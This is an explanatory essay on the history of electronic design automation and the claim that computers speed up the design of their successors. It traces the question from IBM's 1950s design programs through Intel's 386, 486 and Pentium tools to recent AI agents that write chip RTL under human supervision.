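# Electronic design automation and the claim that computers design their own successors

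## How chips are designed and what the feedback claim says

Electronic design automation (EDA) is software that engineers use to turn a description of what a chip should do into a layout that a factory can manufacture. The software runs on computers whose chips engineers designed with earlier versions of it. This is the design loop, in which each generation of computers runs the tools that engineers use to design the next.

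People who argue that technology speeds up its own development often cite chip design, because faster chips make faster computers, which should finish the design work on the next chip sooner. Ray Kurzweil's appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005) presents a small mathematical model of this idea, in which computing power adds to the knowledge of how to build computers and therefore grows exponentially. The newest version of the argument is about AI. In *The EDA Primer*, a guide from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) call using AI chips to design future AI chips the most exciting thing to happen in their industry for decades.

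How far the feedback claim holds depends on which parts of a design project computers do and which parts people do. A very small circuit is enough to show how the work is divided.

### From specification to factory

The specification for a circuit that adds two two-bit numbers mostly describes its inputs and output. Each input lies between 0 and 3, so the sum lies between 0 and 6 and needs three bits. The rest of the specification gives the chip's clock speed and the limits on the circuit's area and power consumption. On a large project, engineers run simulations at this stage to compare possible architectures, but people decide what the product is for, what it may cost and when it has to be on sale.

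An engineer then writes the register-transfer level (RTL), a program-like description of what the circuit computes in each clock cycle. For the adder, this takes about one line, which stores the sum of *a* and *b* in a three-bit register every cycle but doesn't specify how to do the addition. If the engineer mistakenly makes the register two bits wide, 3 plus 3 comes out as 2 because the top bit is lost. Software that checks the code for errors may well flag the mismatch, but only the engineer knows which width is right.

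Verification means checking, before manufacture, that the design meets its specification. A simulator feeds inputs to the RTL and compares the results with the right answers. The two-bit adder has 16 possible pairs of inputs, and a simulator can try them all in an instant. An adder for 64-bit numbers has 2^128 pairs, about 3.4 × 10^38, which is too many for any computer to try. So engineers write rules for legal inputs and have software generate millions of random cases within them, or they use formal tools, which prove mathematically that a property holds for every input. People still decide which properties matter and when the design has been tested enough. Wong and colleagues put verification at up to 70% of a project's total effort, and a full round of tests on a complex chip can take thousands of hours of processor time.

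Logic synthesis translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. A logic gate is a small circuit of a few transistors that computes a basic function such as AND or NOT. One textbook solution for the adder looks like this, with 1 marking the upper bit of each input, 0 the lower bit, and *c* the carry:

```
s0 = a0 XOR b0
c  = a0 AND b0
s1 = (a1 XOR b1) XOR c
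s2 = (a1 AND b1) OR (c AND (a1 XOR b1))
```

XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ. Since *a1 XOR b1* appears twice, one gate can serve both lines, and the whole circuit needs seven gates plus the register's three one-bit memories. The software can choose other gates from a library of standard cells, which are pre-designed gates of fixed height. The library may well include the entire upper half of the adder as a single cell. Each gate also comes in several strengths, and the stronger ones leak more power. The synthesis program tries many combinations, trading speed, area and power against each other within limits set by the engineer. In the seven-gate version, the slowest signal passes through three gates in a row and must arrive within one clock period, which is 0.2 billionths of a second at 5 GHz. Another program then proves that the netlist and the RTL compute the same function, because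 synthesis software has bugs.

In the next step, place and route, software chooses where each cell sits and how the wires between the cells run. The adder's ten cells can stand in a single row in 3,628,800 different orders. A real chip has millions of cells, so the program looks for a good arrangement rather than the best one. It then runs the wires through a stack of metal layers, about ten in a cheap phone chip and up to 19 in an AI processor. The engineer draws the floorplan, which assigns a region of the chip to each large block, and plans the power supply. If signals arrive late, the engineer may have to rewrite the RTL. Other programs check the finished layout against the netlist and the factory's geometric rules, which number in the thousands for an advanced process.

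Tape-out is when the finished design is sent to be manufactured; the name dates from the use of magnetic tape. The first chips usually come back eight to twelve weeks later. If they do not work, the team corrects the design and may have to pay for a new set of masks, the patterned plates the factory uses to print each layer. A set for an advanced process costs tens of millions of dollars, so somebody has to judge before tape-out whether the remaining risk is worth taking.

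AI agents have recently taken over much of the work described here as the engineer's. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, gave an agent a 219-word requirements document for a small processor. The document specified the instruction set, a simple five-stage structure and a target clock rate of 1.6 GHz. In twelve hours the agent wrote and tested the RTL and produced a layout with a clock rate of 1.48 GHz, and people chose when to end the run. Similarly, in Itoh and Kadomoto's *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a human set goals, suggested directions, approved the work and decided when to stop, while agents wrote and verified all the RTL. The logs for three improvements kept in the final processor contain 11 messages from the human and 29 candidate designs from the agents. Neither design was manufactured. The first project ended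 with a layout file, and the second ran its processor on an FPGA, a chip whose logic users can reconfigure after manufacture.

### Why drawing by hand stopped working

In the early 1970s people did nearly all of this work by hand. *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel*, a history of the company's design tools by Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, describes how engineers there worked out circuits transistor by transistor with pencil and paper, then gave their drawings to layout draftsmen. Technicians used knives to cut the pattern of each layer out of a red film called rubylith, and a camera shrank the result by a factor of up to 100. To check a layout, people pinned plots of it to a wall or spread them on a light table and looked for errors, according to engineers' recollections in *From CAD To CAE To EDA, Design Tools Have Wrestled With Complexity*, published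 by the trade magazine Electronic Design in 2002.

Designing by hand was good enough for Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, which had 2,300 transistors. The Pentium of 1993 had 3.1 million, about 1,350 times as many. If the effort had grown in proportion, work that occupied one person in 1971 would have occupied 1,350 people in 1993. Even that estimate is optimistic, because a bigger layout has more places where an error can go unnoticed, and a single error can ruin the chip. Gelsinger and colleagues wrote that hiring could not have delivered such growth. Companies automated the masks first because they contain the most separate objects. They then automated placement and wiring, and finally the logic.

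Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, had touched on the problem in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), which predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, reaching 65,000 by 1975. Gelsinger and colleagues remember the article as a warning that design might not keep up, but the text is milder. Moore assumed that the industry would be able to build such chips and asked when it would pay to do so, given the cost of engineering each new design. He suggested that a manufacturer could spread that cost over many identical copies, or that perhaps "newly devised design automation procedures" could go from logic diagram to finished circuit "without any special engineering".

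Moore raised the worry openly fourteen years later, in a 1979 conference talk titled *Are We Really Ready for VLSI2?* VLSI stands for very-large-scale integration, the next step up in chip complexity. Moore reported that the person-months needed to define, design and lay out a complex chip were doubling every two and two-thirds years. With the price of a person-month rising by 10% a year, the cost of design doubled every two years, while the cost of manufacture hardly depended on complexity. Design was on course to cost more than manufacture. Moore argued that manufacturing technology was no longer the limit, except for memory chips.

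In the talk, Moore expected complexity to double every two years, somewhat faster than the person-months, so the same figures imply that the output of a person-month was growing by about 9% a year. Better design software would not have helped much with one part of the trouble he described, which was that nobody had a clear idea what to make with a million transistors other than memory.

### Two readings of the record

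Chips kept growing, so designers evidently found a way to design them. One reading is that the feedback loop sped up progress, with each generation of computers reducing the work of designing the next and new chips arriving at an increasing rate. Another is that the loop let engineers keep up, because designs became harder about as fast as the tools improved and the saved labour went into the extra complexity. Both accounts can appear in the same source. *Computer Aided Design Tools Developed for ICs*, a short online history from the Computer History Museum, describes engineers using computers to speed up design, then a few lines later describes the tools as allowing productivity to "keep pace" with complexity.

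Much of the disagreement is about what progress is supposed to be faster than. Nobody could have drawn the Pentium by hand on any sensible schedule, so both sides can accept that the tools made progress faster than it would have been without them. But if a technology accelerates itself, its rate of progress must also rise as the tools get better, and people who hold the second reading deny that this happens.

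Some current figures support the denial. Wong and colleagues estimate that chip complexity grows by roughly 50% a year and design productivity by about 20%. At those rates, the effort per chip grows by 25% a year (1.5/1.2 = 1.25) and doubles about every three years. The estimates are too rough to rely on heavily, but this doubling time is close to Moore's 1979 figure of two and two-thirds years, even after nearly half a century of better tools.

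### Four measures

Designer productivity is the amount of logic that one engineer completes in a year, usually measured in gates per designer-year. The chip industry's joint forecast, the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2011), put it at 4,000 gates in 1990, so a million gates took 250 designer-years. Rising productivity does little to decide between the two readings, because both predict it. The number also depends on how one counts design reuse, where a team builds a chip from existing blocks. The total can include the gates in those blocks even though nobody designed them again.

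The number of engineers per chip is more telling. The labour in a chip is a simple quotient:

designer-years per chip = gates per chip ÷ gates per designer-year

Transistor counts at Intel rose about fourfold with each new processor. If designers' productivity also rises fourfold, the same number of people still work for the same length of time, and the whole gain goes into a larger chip. Labour falls only if productivity grows faster than complexity. Krishna and colleagues report that a new chip at today's leading edge typically takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months.

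The number of months per generation is the measure closest to the claim itself. If the loop accelerates progress, the intervals between generations should shrink. Albert Yu, who ran Intel's microprocessor division, backed new design tools in the 1980s to keep new generations coming every two years, which fits the second reading. Intervals are an imperfect measure, though, because a new chip may also have to wait for the next process generation, the step in manufacturing technology that fits more transistors into the same area. In that case, a steady interval is weak evidence of how quickly the designers could have worked.

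Finally, defects that reach silicon matter because any team can meet a deadline by testing less. A shorter schedule is an improvement only if the chips still work, and a team that reaches tape-out early but then needs a second and a third version has saved less time than its tape-out date suggests. The usual measure is first-silicon success, which means that the first manufactured version is good enough to go into production. In an industry survey, Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents on chip projects reported it, down from 14.4% in 2024. Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist who presented the results, warns that the survey does not identify a cause.

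### Where a gain comes from

Even if productivity rises, the loop may not be the cause. Faster computers, better algorithms and new ways of working can all produce the same improvement, and only faster computers come directly from the loop.

Itoh and Kadomoto isolated the effect of hardware unusually cleanly by running the same processor design through the same benchmark, first in a software simulator and then on an FPGA. The run took 3.91 hours in the simulator and 24.5 minutes on the FPGA, including preparation. The speed also changed a decision. One variant of an earlier design won a ten-round trial but was about 10% slower over 8,000 rounds, and the agents dropped it hours before the simulator could have confirmed the result.

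A better algorithm, by contrast, helps even on an old machine. Pentium engineers used to check hand-drawn circuits against the RTL by simulating both. A new program compared the two mathematically instead and finished in a fraction of the time. Tools have plenty of room for such gains because no computer can find the exact best answer to most layout and logic problems. They rely on shortcuts instead, and people keep finding better ones.

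Changes in how people work are the easiest to overlook. The ITRS list of productivity improvements includes a 63.6% gain in 1995 for the "tall-thin engineer", someone able to take a block from RTL to layout, which is more a job description than a piece of software. Scheduling on shared computers could matter too. Wally Rhines, who had worked at Texas Instruments, told Electronic Design that engineers using the corporate mainframe got nothing done in the last two weeks of a quarter because the finance staff were closing the books. Giving engineers their own workstations solved that problem, regardless of how fast the workstations were.

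In practice, the causes of a productivity gain arrive together. The people who drew the Pentium's layout had a new editing program but kept using it in the old way, shape by shape. Then Intel gave them basic training and a set of automation tools, and their productivity tripled within weeks. Gelsinger and colleagues took this as a lesson about the human factor, which seems fair, but nobody can now work out how much of the gain came from the training and how much from the tools.

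## IBM mainframes designed with earlier IBM mainframes, 1950s to 1981

IBM's mainframes are the earliest well-documented case of the design loop, because the company recorded which of its computers ran the design programs for later ones. Case, Correia and colleagues, in *Design Automation in IBM*, told the story from the inside in 1981. They began with a strong claim, that using computers to design computers had made the previous thirty years of growth possible. Their figures cover three stages:

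| | Transistor cards | Small modules and early chips | Chips with hundreds of circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical large processor | 7094 II | 3033 | 3081 |
| Logic circuits in it | 9,000 | 90,000 | 460,000 |
| Computers that ran the design programs | 704, 705 | 7094, System/360 | System/370 |
| Storage for design data | tape | tape | disk |

A logic circuit here is roughly a gate. The table shows the loop in both the 7094 family and the line of machines that began with System/360, each of which appears first as a product and then as a design tool. The circuit count grew 51-fold over the three stages. Part of the last jump may reflect how the circuits were counted, since the 3081 had two linked processors, according to Datapro's equipment guide *IBM 3081* (1982). Case and colleagues do not say whether the 460,000 circuits include both.

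### Clerks, draftsmen and the IBM 704

The idea goes back at least to Dunwell's *Automation of design* (1955), an internal memo for Stretch, IBM's project to build a very fast transistor computer. Another Stretch memo listed the obvious jobs for a design program, such as wiring and parts lists, and some less obvious ones, such as arranging the circuits well and simulating the machine. IBM later automated them in roughly that order.

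The immediate problem was keeping design records accurate, because draftsmen drew the logic diagrams for the 701 to 705 computers and people wrote later changes onto printed copies by hand. IBM's first design program, in 1958, only tracked which changes each product had received and started the process of installing new ones at customers' sites. Paul Case, who led the design automation group, told the computing society ACM (2016) that dozens of engineers could be working on separate parts of a machine with tens of thousands of connections.

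*The Recording, Checking, and Printing of Logic Diagrams* (Kloomok, Case and Graff, 1958) describes the next system, which handled the diagrams themselves. An engineer sketched up to 45 logic blocks freehand on a printed grid. Clerks called transcribers, who needed about a week's training and no knowledge of circuits, coded the sketch for punching onto cards. A 704 or 705 added the card data to a master tape, checked the logic against the design rules, listed the errors and printed a clean diagram. The engineer marked any changes on the printout and sent it back to be processed again.

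Most of the time went into preparing the computer's input. Transcribing and punching one page took two and a half to three hours of human work. The computer then needed a minute to update the tape, 70 seconds to check the page and 45 seconds to prepare it for printing, or just under three minutes in all. For a typical machine with 1,000 pages, that comes to 2,500 to 3,000 hours of clerical work and about 49 hours of computer time, before any changes. A computer ten times as fast would have saved about 44 hours of computer time without reducing the clerical work.

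Kloomok and colleagues listed among the system's disadvantages the slow transcription and the risk that a change in circuit design could make several months of programming obsolete. They also wrote that printing the diagrams by computer saved many hours of drafting, but they gave no figure, so the net saving in labour is unknown.

Automating the wiring gave a clearer gain. The circuit cards plugged into panels, and each panel had between 300 and 1,200 connections on its back. The wiring program looked for short routes, checked whether neighbouring wires would interfere, and moved those that would or replaced them with twisted pairs or coaxial cable. A typical panel took about 20 minutes on the 704. Kloomok and colleagues wrote that doing the job by hand "taxes human capacity". A small change to the logic could have produced a completely different wiring plan, so the program also worked out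 how to fit the change into the existing wires. IBM fed the results to automatic machines that attached the wires.

All this depended on a standard catalogue of circuit cards, which IBM had introduced for its transistor computers. Because the set of parts was limited, programmers could write down the rules for combining them. Engineers still designed the logic and decided where each block went on the page.

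### System/360 and the wiring problem

*Solid Logic Design Automation* (Spence, Griffith and colleagues, 1964) describes IBM 7090 programs that the company used in designing System/360. The 7090 was much faster than the 704. One sample calculation took about 30 seconds on the 704 and about 5 seconds on the 7090, according to IBM's *709/7090 General Information Manual* (1960).

In System/360, tracks etched onto boards replaced most of the loose wires. Each board had two wiring layers, one mainly for horizontal tracks and the other mainly for vertical ones, with a fixed number of tracks in each channel. Tracks on the same layer cannot cross, so a connection made early can block a later one. IBM therefore needed programs to assign circuits to cards, place the cards on the board, and route the tracks.

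A quick method routed the longest connections first. A slower one, called maze-running, then searched outward from one end of a connection until it reached the other. Together they completed 80 to 100% of the connections, and people fitted the rest by hand or attached yellow wires to the surface of the board. According to the Computer History Museum, engineers at IBM's Fishkill site were laying out circuit modules on graphical displays by 1966, and a computer checked the designs and converted them into mask patterns.

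Wiring became harder as packages grew. IBM engineers had noticed a regularity, known as Rent's rule, in the number of outside connections that a chip or board needs:

T = A × C^p

Here *C* is the number of parts in the package, *A* is the average number of connections each part uses, *T* is the number of connections from the package to the outside, and *p* lies between 1/2 and 3/4. A package of 100 parts with ten connections each would need between 100 and about 316 outside connections. IBM's researchers showed that the rule also implies longer average wires in larger packages, so each circuit takes up more wiring space. The design programs had to handle more circuits and more wiring per circuit.

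The rule also let engineers estimate in advance whether they could wire a proposed chip. By about 1980 the programs placed and wired a chip in one to two hours on a large System/370, and completed 96% of the connections on more than 90% of chips. Someone had to finish the remaining connections at a terminal, because wires can't be added inside a chip after it is made.

### Simulation and factory tests

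IBM's design programs for the System/360 generation were the first to include a logic simulator. It recalculated only the gates that the latest change could affect, which reduced its running time. At first, engineers had to write every test input by hand. Two IBM engineers, Hackl and Carlstrom, then linked the simulator to the system for writing microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor, and used the microcode to test the simulated hardware.

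Some of the largest savings in computing time came from mathematics. Circuits with feedback can oscillate, and the old method needed 2^n passes to confirm that a circuit with *n* feedback signals was oscillating. Edward Eichelberger added a third value, "unknown", to the usual 0 and 1, which lowered the limit to 2n passes. For a circuit with ten feedback signals, this reduced the limit from 1,024 passes to 20 on the same computer.

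Testing finished parts for manufacturing faults was a harder problem. IBM had tested its early cards with every combination of inputs, but this became impractical once a card held more than 10 or 20 circuits. The new programs started with a particular fault, traced its effect forward to an output where it would show, then traced back to find the inputs that would reveal it.

This worked well for logic without memory but badly for everything else. By 1969 the programs were missing their targets on the more complex cards, and engineers often had to add tests by hand. IBM had recognised early that the time to simulate faults could grow with the cube of the circuit's size. At that rate, a circuit ten times as large needs a thousand times as much computing, and a computer six times as fast can handle a circuit only about 1.8 times as large in the same time.

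IBM eventually changed the circuits to suit the software. Eichelberger proposed linking all the memory elements on a chip into a chain so that a tester could set and read each one. The programs then had to deal only with the memory-free logic between them. IBM had used a similar idea in System/360, where it considered about 5% extra hardware reasonable. It applied the new scheme to the 3081, using some of the extra circuits on denser chips to make the design work manageable.

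### How IBM verified the 3081

The 3081 used chips with hundreds of circuits each. Mistakes on them were expensive because engineers could rewire a faulty board, but a faulty chip needed a new layout and another manufacturing run. *IBM 3081 System Overview and Technology* (Collins, 1982) presented the project as having established how to design and build a fast computer from such chips.

It was also the first product to rely on simulation to check its functions, according to *EDA in IBM* (Darringer, Davidson and colleagues, 2000). The team began with an RTL specification, which they could simulate before finishing the gate-level design. They also measured how much of the specification the simulations exercised.

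Ordinary simulators of the time tracked every signal change through the circuit, along with its delay. In the 3081, a clock controlled when the memory elements changed, so the team needed only the signal values at the end of each cycle. Their simulator worked through the logic once per cycle in a fixed order and ignored delays. This made it 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary simulators, without a faster computer.

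Ignoring delays meant that another program had to check them. IBM had written one in the late 1960s that calculated the delay along every path through a circuit, but engineers rarely used it because it took too long and printed too much. A later program worked block by block instead of path by path and took far less time. A signal that passes through 20 stages with two possible routes at each has over a million possible paths, but only 40 stretches of circuit to examine.

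The team still had to show that the gates matched the specification. IBM's software translated the specification into simple reference logic, and an equivalence checker compared this with the engineers' design. The checker used Shannon's expansion, a rule for splitting a logical formula into two cases by setting one input to 0 and then to 1. Take two formulas for the carry when adding three bits:

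```
(a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b))
(a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c)
```

Both reduce to *a AND b* when *c* is 0 and to *a OR b* when *c* is 1, which proves without simulation that they agree for every input. Real circuits have far too many inputs to handle every one this way, so engineers chose points at which to cut the logic into smaller pieces. Because of these proofs, the 3081 team did not have to check functions again at gate level. Intel later used the same kind of comparison on the Pentium.

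The team found 84% of the 3081's logic problems before the hardware was built. By 2000 IBM's standard was above 96%, so the share missed at that stage had fallen from 16% to under 4%. Darringer and colleagues do not give the number of problems behind either percentage. If a later design had four times as many problems as the 3081, about the same number could still have reached the hardware.

Even with these methods, ordinary mainframes were slow at simulating their successors. A System/370-class mainframe ran a software model of a complete multiprocessor system at about half a cycle per second. IBM built a special-purpose machine, the Engineering Verification Engine, which ran such models at 250 to 1,000 cycles per second. Intel later used a 3081 to lay out the 386.

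### What the computers replaced

Draftsmen no longer had to redraw diagrams after every change, but the early system needed transcribers to code them. The 1958 timings imply 15 to 20 logic blocks per page. If each of the 3081's 460,000 circuits had been one block, its diagrams would have filled 23,000 to 31,000 pages, and one clerk would have needed roughly 30 to 45 years to code them at the old rate. By 1981 engineers were moving to interactive terminals. The first tools had introduced much of the clerical labour that the later tools avoided.

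Prototypes disappeared more slowly. Engineers working with the first dense chips often built a trial version of the machine from older parts to see whether the logic worked. According to Case and colleagues, engineers gradually switched to simulation because such prototypes were difficult to build for denser technology. Simulation surely saved work too.

We can't calculate how many people or months these programs saved, because neither Case and colleagues nor Darringer and colleagues give the design time or team size for the 7094 II, the 3033 or the 3081. Kloomok and colleagues expected shorter delays to cut project budgets substantially, but did not report a budget. They also wrote that, without computers to do the detailed work, there would be every reason to doubt whether a new development project was feasible. This supports the view that the programs made larger machines possible, though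 it comes from people who had built the programs.

The available dates do not show generations arriving faster. Kloomok and colleagues described the programs for transistor cards in 1958. IBM announced System/360 about six years later, in 1964, and the 3081 about sixteen years after that, in November 1980. The comparison is crude, because the dates mark changes in circuit technology and IBM sold many other computers in between, including the 3033. System/360 was also a family of processors with widely differing performance, as Padegs explained in *System/360 and Beyond*. Some of the labour that IBM saved may have gone into designing more models at once.

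IBM began work in 1968 on what became the Engineering Design System. *Evolution of the Engineering Design System Data Base* (Sanborn, 1982) identified it as the system used for the 3081. The first 3081s reached customers in late 1981, thirteen years after that work began. By then, Case and colleagues wrote, progress in design algorithms sometimes determined how much of a chip's potential density and speed engineers could use.

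In 1973 IBM engineers fitted about four times as much logic onto a two-chip microprocessor by tuning the circuits individually, but they had to adjust the circuits again whenever the placement or wiring changed. IBM's Rochester laboratory developed a more regular layout that avoided this repeated work, making design faster but the chips less dense.

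## Logic synthesis and automatic layout in Intel's 386, 486 and Pentium

Intel accepted a similar loss of density on the 386 processor of 1985 so that software could lay out part of the chip. Lattin (1979), of Intel, had predicted in *VLSI Design Methodology* that a chip with 100,000 transistors would take 60 man-years with the methods of the day. The 386 had about 275,000, which at the same rate means 165 man-years, but Intel scheduled only 50, according to Shirriff (2024), in *Reverse engineering standard cell logic in the Intel 386 processor*. The comparison is loose, because much of the chip consisted of repeated structures and the team reused some blocks from the 286. Still, the plan assumed that each person would produce much more than before, and the project began to fall behind.

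Fairly late in the design, the team decided to use automatic place and route for parts of the chip. In seven weeks it placed and wired 2,254 gates, containing more than 10,000 devices. The decision was a gamble, since Intel could not have manufactured the chip if the software had packed the gates too loosely, but the team finished ahead of schedule.

### An IBM mainframe running Unix

The 386 engineers disliked the operating systems on Intel's computers and wanted Unix. The only available machine big enough was an IBM 370-168. Intel later replaced it with a 3081, which IBM had designed with its System/370 computers. Pat Gelsinger, then a junior engineer, set up the whole team inside his own user account. Gelsinger and colleagues recall that they had ample computing time on the 3081 to try different layout settings.

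In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Pat Gelsinger* (2019), Gelsinger recalls computers crashing and jobs failing to finish in the final months, while he was assembling the chip's design data for tape-out. At about 23, he told Intel's top executives, including Gordon Moore, that they had to fix the computers if they wanted the chip. His team also fought over computer time with the designers of the 432, another Intel processor.

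The chip may show evidence of this shortage. Shirriff (2025), in *Unusual circuits in the Intel 386's standard cell logic*, found a lone transistor in the wiring space between two columns of cells. Redoing the cell layout took many hours on the mainframe, and Shirriff guesses that someone added the transistor by hand to avoid another run. If so, a faster computer would have changed how the engineers worked.

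At this point, engineers were using an IBM mainframe to help design an Intel microprocessor, so the computer and the chip belonged to different families. They began using Intel's own chips as well with the 486.

### From a table of ones and zeros to gates

On the 286, engineers translated the RTL into circuit diagrams by hand, then simulated both and compared every signal in every clock period. For the 386 and 486, Intel used programs from the University of California, Berkeley, for parts of this translation. The method has three steps, which a small control circuit can illustrate.

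Suppose that input *a* chooses between inputs *b* and *c*, and *d* switches the output *f* on. With *d* at 1, the output copies *b* when *a* is 1 and *c* when *a* is 0. Of the 16 combinations of inputs, four make *f* equal to 1:

```
a b c d
0 0 1 1
0 1 1 1
1 1 0 1
1 1 1 1
```

The first step is two-level minimization, which looks for the smallest circuit made of one layer of AND gates feeding an OR gate. Using one AND gate per row would work but waste gates. The first two rows differ only in *b*, so a single term can replace them: *NOT a AND c AND d*. The last two differ only in *c* and merge into *a AND b AND d*. The second and fourth rows could also merge, into *b AND c AND d*, but the other two terms already cover both rows, so this one is redundant. That leaves:

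```
f = (NOT a AND c AND d) OR (a AND b AND d)
```

Intel built the 386 in CMOS. In this type of circuit, an inverter takes two transistors, and a NAND gate (an AND gate with its output inverted) takes two per input. With NAND gates replacing both the AND layer and the OR gate, a direct translation of the four rows needs 46 transistors, while the minimized version needs 18.

Hand methods quickly become impractical as the number of inputs grows. The truth table for a function of 20 inputs has 1,048,576 rows, and the time needed to find the smallest set of terms can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Berkeley's Espresso program usually produces a very good set without guaranteeing the smallest. It enlarges each term to cover as many rows as the function allows and removes redundant terms. It then shrinks the remaining terms and enlarges them again to look for better ones, stopping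 when this no longer helps. *Multiple-Valued Logic Minimization for PLA Synthesis* (Rudell, 1986) describes both exact methods and shortcuts of this kind.

The 286 had a handful of programmable logic arrays (PLAs), which are regular grids that hold two-level logic. The 386 team found that the software produced such good results with ordinary gates that they converted all the small PLAs to gates, which gave the software larger blocks of logic to improve.

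The second step drops the two-layer limit. Both terms of *f* contain *d*, so the formula can be factored like ordinary algebra:

```
f = d AND ((NOT a AND c) OR (a AND b))
```

By itself this saves little. But if a second output makes the same choice between *b* and *c* and has its own switch, *e*, the circuit can make the choice once and use the result twice. Berkeley's program MIS searched for such shared pieces across large blocks of logic. Sharing may slow a circuit down, because signals can pass through more gates in a row and one gate may have to drive several others. MIS therefore included methods for meeting timing limits as well as for reducing area (Brayton, Rudell and colleagues, 1987). According to an early description of the program, reprinted as Brayton (2003), MIS redesigned pieces of an industrial chip and the results compared favourably with the manual versions.

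The third step, mapping, replaces the abstract logic with cells from the library. In Intel's system, MIS produced a network of generic NAND gates. Mapping software, which Berkeley wrote at Intel's request, then searched for combinations of real cells that did the same job. Shirriff found about 70 types of cell in the 386, including an AND-NOR, which combines AND gates with a NOR gate (an OR gate with its output inverted). One eight-transistor AND-NOR cell can make the whole choice between *b* and *c*, in inverted form. An inverter for *a* adds two transistors, and each output needs six more for its switch. The circuit with two outputs then takes 22 transistors, compared with 34 if each output has its own minimized two-level circuit.

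### Placing cells by simulated annealing

Intel then used TimberWolf, a program written at Berkeley by the graduate student Carl Sechen, to position the gates. One member of the 386 team later said that management would never have allowed a student's program such an important role if they had known. *The TimberWolf Placement and Routing Package* (Sechen and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 1985) describes how the program works. It uses simulated annealing, a method that came from researchers at IBM and is named after the slow cooling of metal.

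TimberWolf gives every arrangement of cells a cost, and lower is better:

C = W + Σ (overlap + 3)² + 5 × Σ |row length − target length|

*W* is the estimated total length of the wires. For each connection, the program draws the smallest rectangle around the points to be joined and adds the rectangle's width to its height. The second term penalizes each pair of overlapping cells, and the third penalizes rows that are too long or too short. Overlaps are impossible on a real chip, but allowing them temporarily lets the program move one cell without pushing all its neighbours aside. The constants 3 and 5 worked best in experiments.

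The program starts with a random arrangement and makes small random changes, moving one cell or swapping two. It always accepts a change that leaves the cost the same or lower. If the cost rises by ΔC, it accepts the change with probability

p = exp(−ΔC/T)

where *T* is a number called the temperature. In practice the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the change if the number is below *p*.

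Suppose a move shortens the wires by 15 units but makes two cells overlap by 2. The overlap penalty is (2 + 3)² = 25, so the cost rises by 10. Early in the run, with *T* at 20, *p* is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. If the random number is 0.35, the program accepts the move. Later, with *T* at 2, *p* is exp(−5), or about 0.007, and the program would reject the move with the same random number.

The program accepts some bad moves because, if it took only improvements, it would stop at the first arrangement that no single move could improve, even if a much better one existed. At a high temperature, it can escape such arrangements. As the temperature falls, it accepts fewer bad moves and also limits how far a cell can move.

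TimberWolf lowers the temperature in stages, multiplying it each time by a factor that is usually between 0.8 and 0.95. It cools most slowly while the cost is falling fastest. Cooling from 20 to 2 takes 11 stages at a factor of 0.8 and 45 at 0.95. The program tries at least 100 changes per cell at every stage and stops when the cost hasn't changed for three stages in a row.

TimberWolf's largest test circuit had 2,700 cells and needed 75 million changes. At 300 microseconds each, these took more than six hours on an IBM 3081 mainframe. The same job took 84 hours on a VAX-780, a popular smaller computer. Intel had provided the time on the 3081 for testing TimberWolf, so the mainframe helped develop the program as well as run it.

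Careful programming also saved time. The time per change did not depend on the number of cells, because the program kept the cells sorted by position and only had to check for overlaps nearby. Looking up values of the exponential function in a table, instead of calculating them, cut each evaluation on the VAX from 107 to 44 microseconds, which saves an hour and three quarters over 100 million evaluations.

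The best evidence of saved labour comes from another chip company, American Microsystems. Its designers spent about four months laying out a 1,500-cell circuit by hand. They gave up at the tape-out deadline, when their layout was on course to be 10% larger than the one based on TimberWolf's placement. TimberWolf had taken 20 hours on a VAX. At Intel, TimberWolf made one 1,000-cell circuit 10% smaller than manual placement did, and another 25% smaller than Intel's existing software did. The developers reported these results themselves, but the test is more credible because the designers working by hand had a real deadline.

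TimberWolf's placement then went to a wiring program that Intel wrote because it could not buy a suitable one in 1984. The program repeatedly tried to fit the wires into narrower spaces between the rows. Engineers then looked for signals that arrived too late, swapped in stronger gates and ran the program again. The 386 had two layers of metal where the 286 had one, so horizontal and vertical wires could run on separate layers, as on IBM's System/360 boards. Shirriff credits this manufacturing change with making automatic wiring practical.

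### What people still drew

People still drew the datapath, the part of the chip that stores numbers and does arithmetic on them. On the 386 they also laid out the microcode memory, three large programmable logic arrays (PLAs), and the circuits around the edge that connect the chip to the outside. If the software laid out only the 2,254 gates, it handled about 4% of the chip's transistors.

That percentage understates the saving, because the software took over the part of the chip with the most work per transistor. An engineer can draw one bit of a 32-bit datapath carefully and repeat it 32 times, but control logic has little repetition, so nearly every connection has to be worked out separately.

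Hand layout could still produce denser circuits, but this was not always useful. When Intel moved the 386 to a finer manufacturing process, layout engineers compacted the standard-cell areas. The larger blocks determined the size of the chip, so the saved space was left empty.

The division of labour changed slowly over the next two processors:

| | 386 | 486 | Pentium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 1985 | 1989 | 1993 |
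| Transistors | 275,000 | 1.2 million | 3.1 million |
| Design computers | IBM 370-168, then 3081 | Unix workstations late in the project, some with 386 chips | Unix workstations, some with 486 chips |
| Software laid out | part of the control logic | nearly all the control logic | control logic |
| People drew | datapath, edge circuits, microcode memory | datapath, most of the instruction decoder | datapath |

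### Four times the transistors

The 486 had more than four times as many transistors as the 386 and reused less of the previous design. It added a floating-point unit, for arithmetic with fractions, and Intel's first on-chip cache, a small fast memory. Management doubted that it could afford, find, train and manage a team large enough to design it the old way, so the engineers set out to go from RTL to layout without drawing any circuit diagrams for the control logic.

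Intel's engineers had to build much of the software first. They wrote the register-transfer-level (RTL) description of the chip in a new Intel language called iHDL. A team in Haifa wrote programs that split each description into blocks of logic between memory elements, ran the blocks through the logic synthesis program MIS and reassembled the results. Placement and wiring software then produced the layout. A new program for assembling the whole chip checked the connections between blocks orders of magnitude faster than before, because it did not have to reconstruct the circuit from the finished layout.

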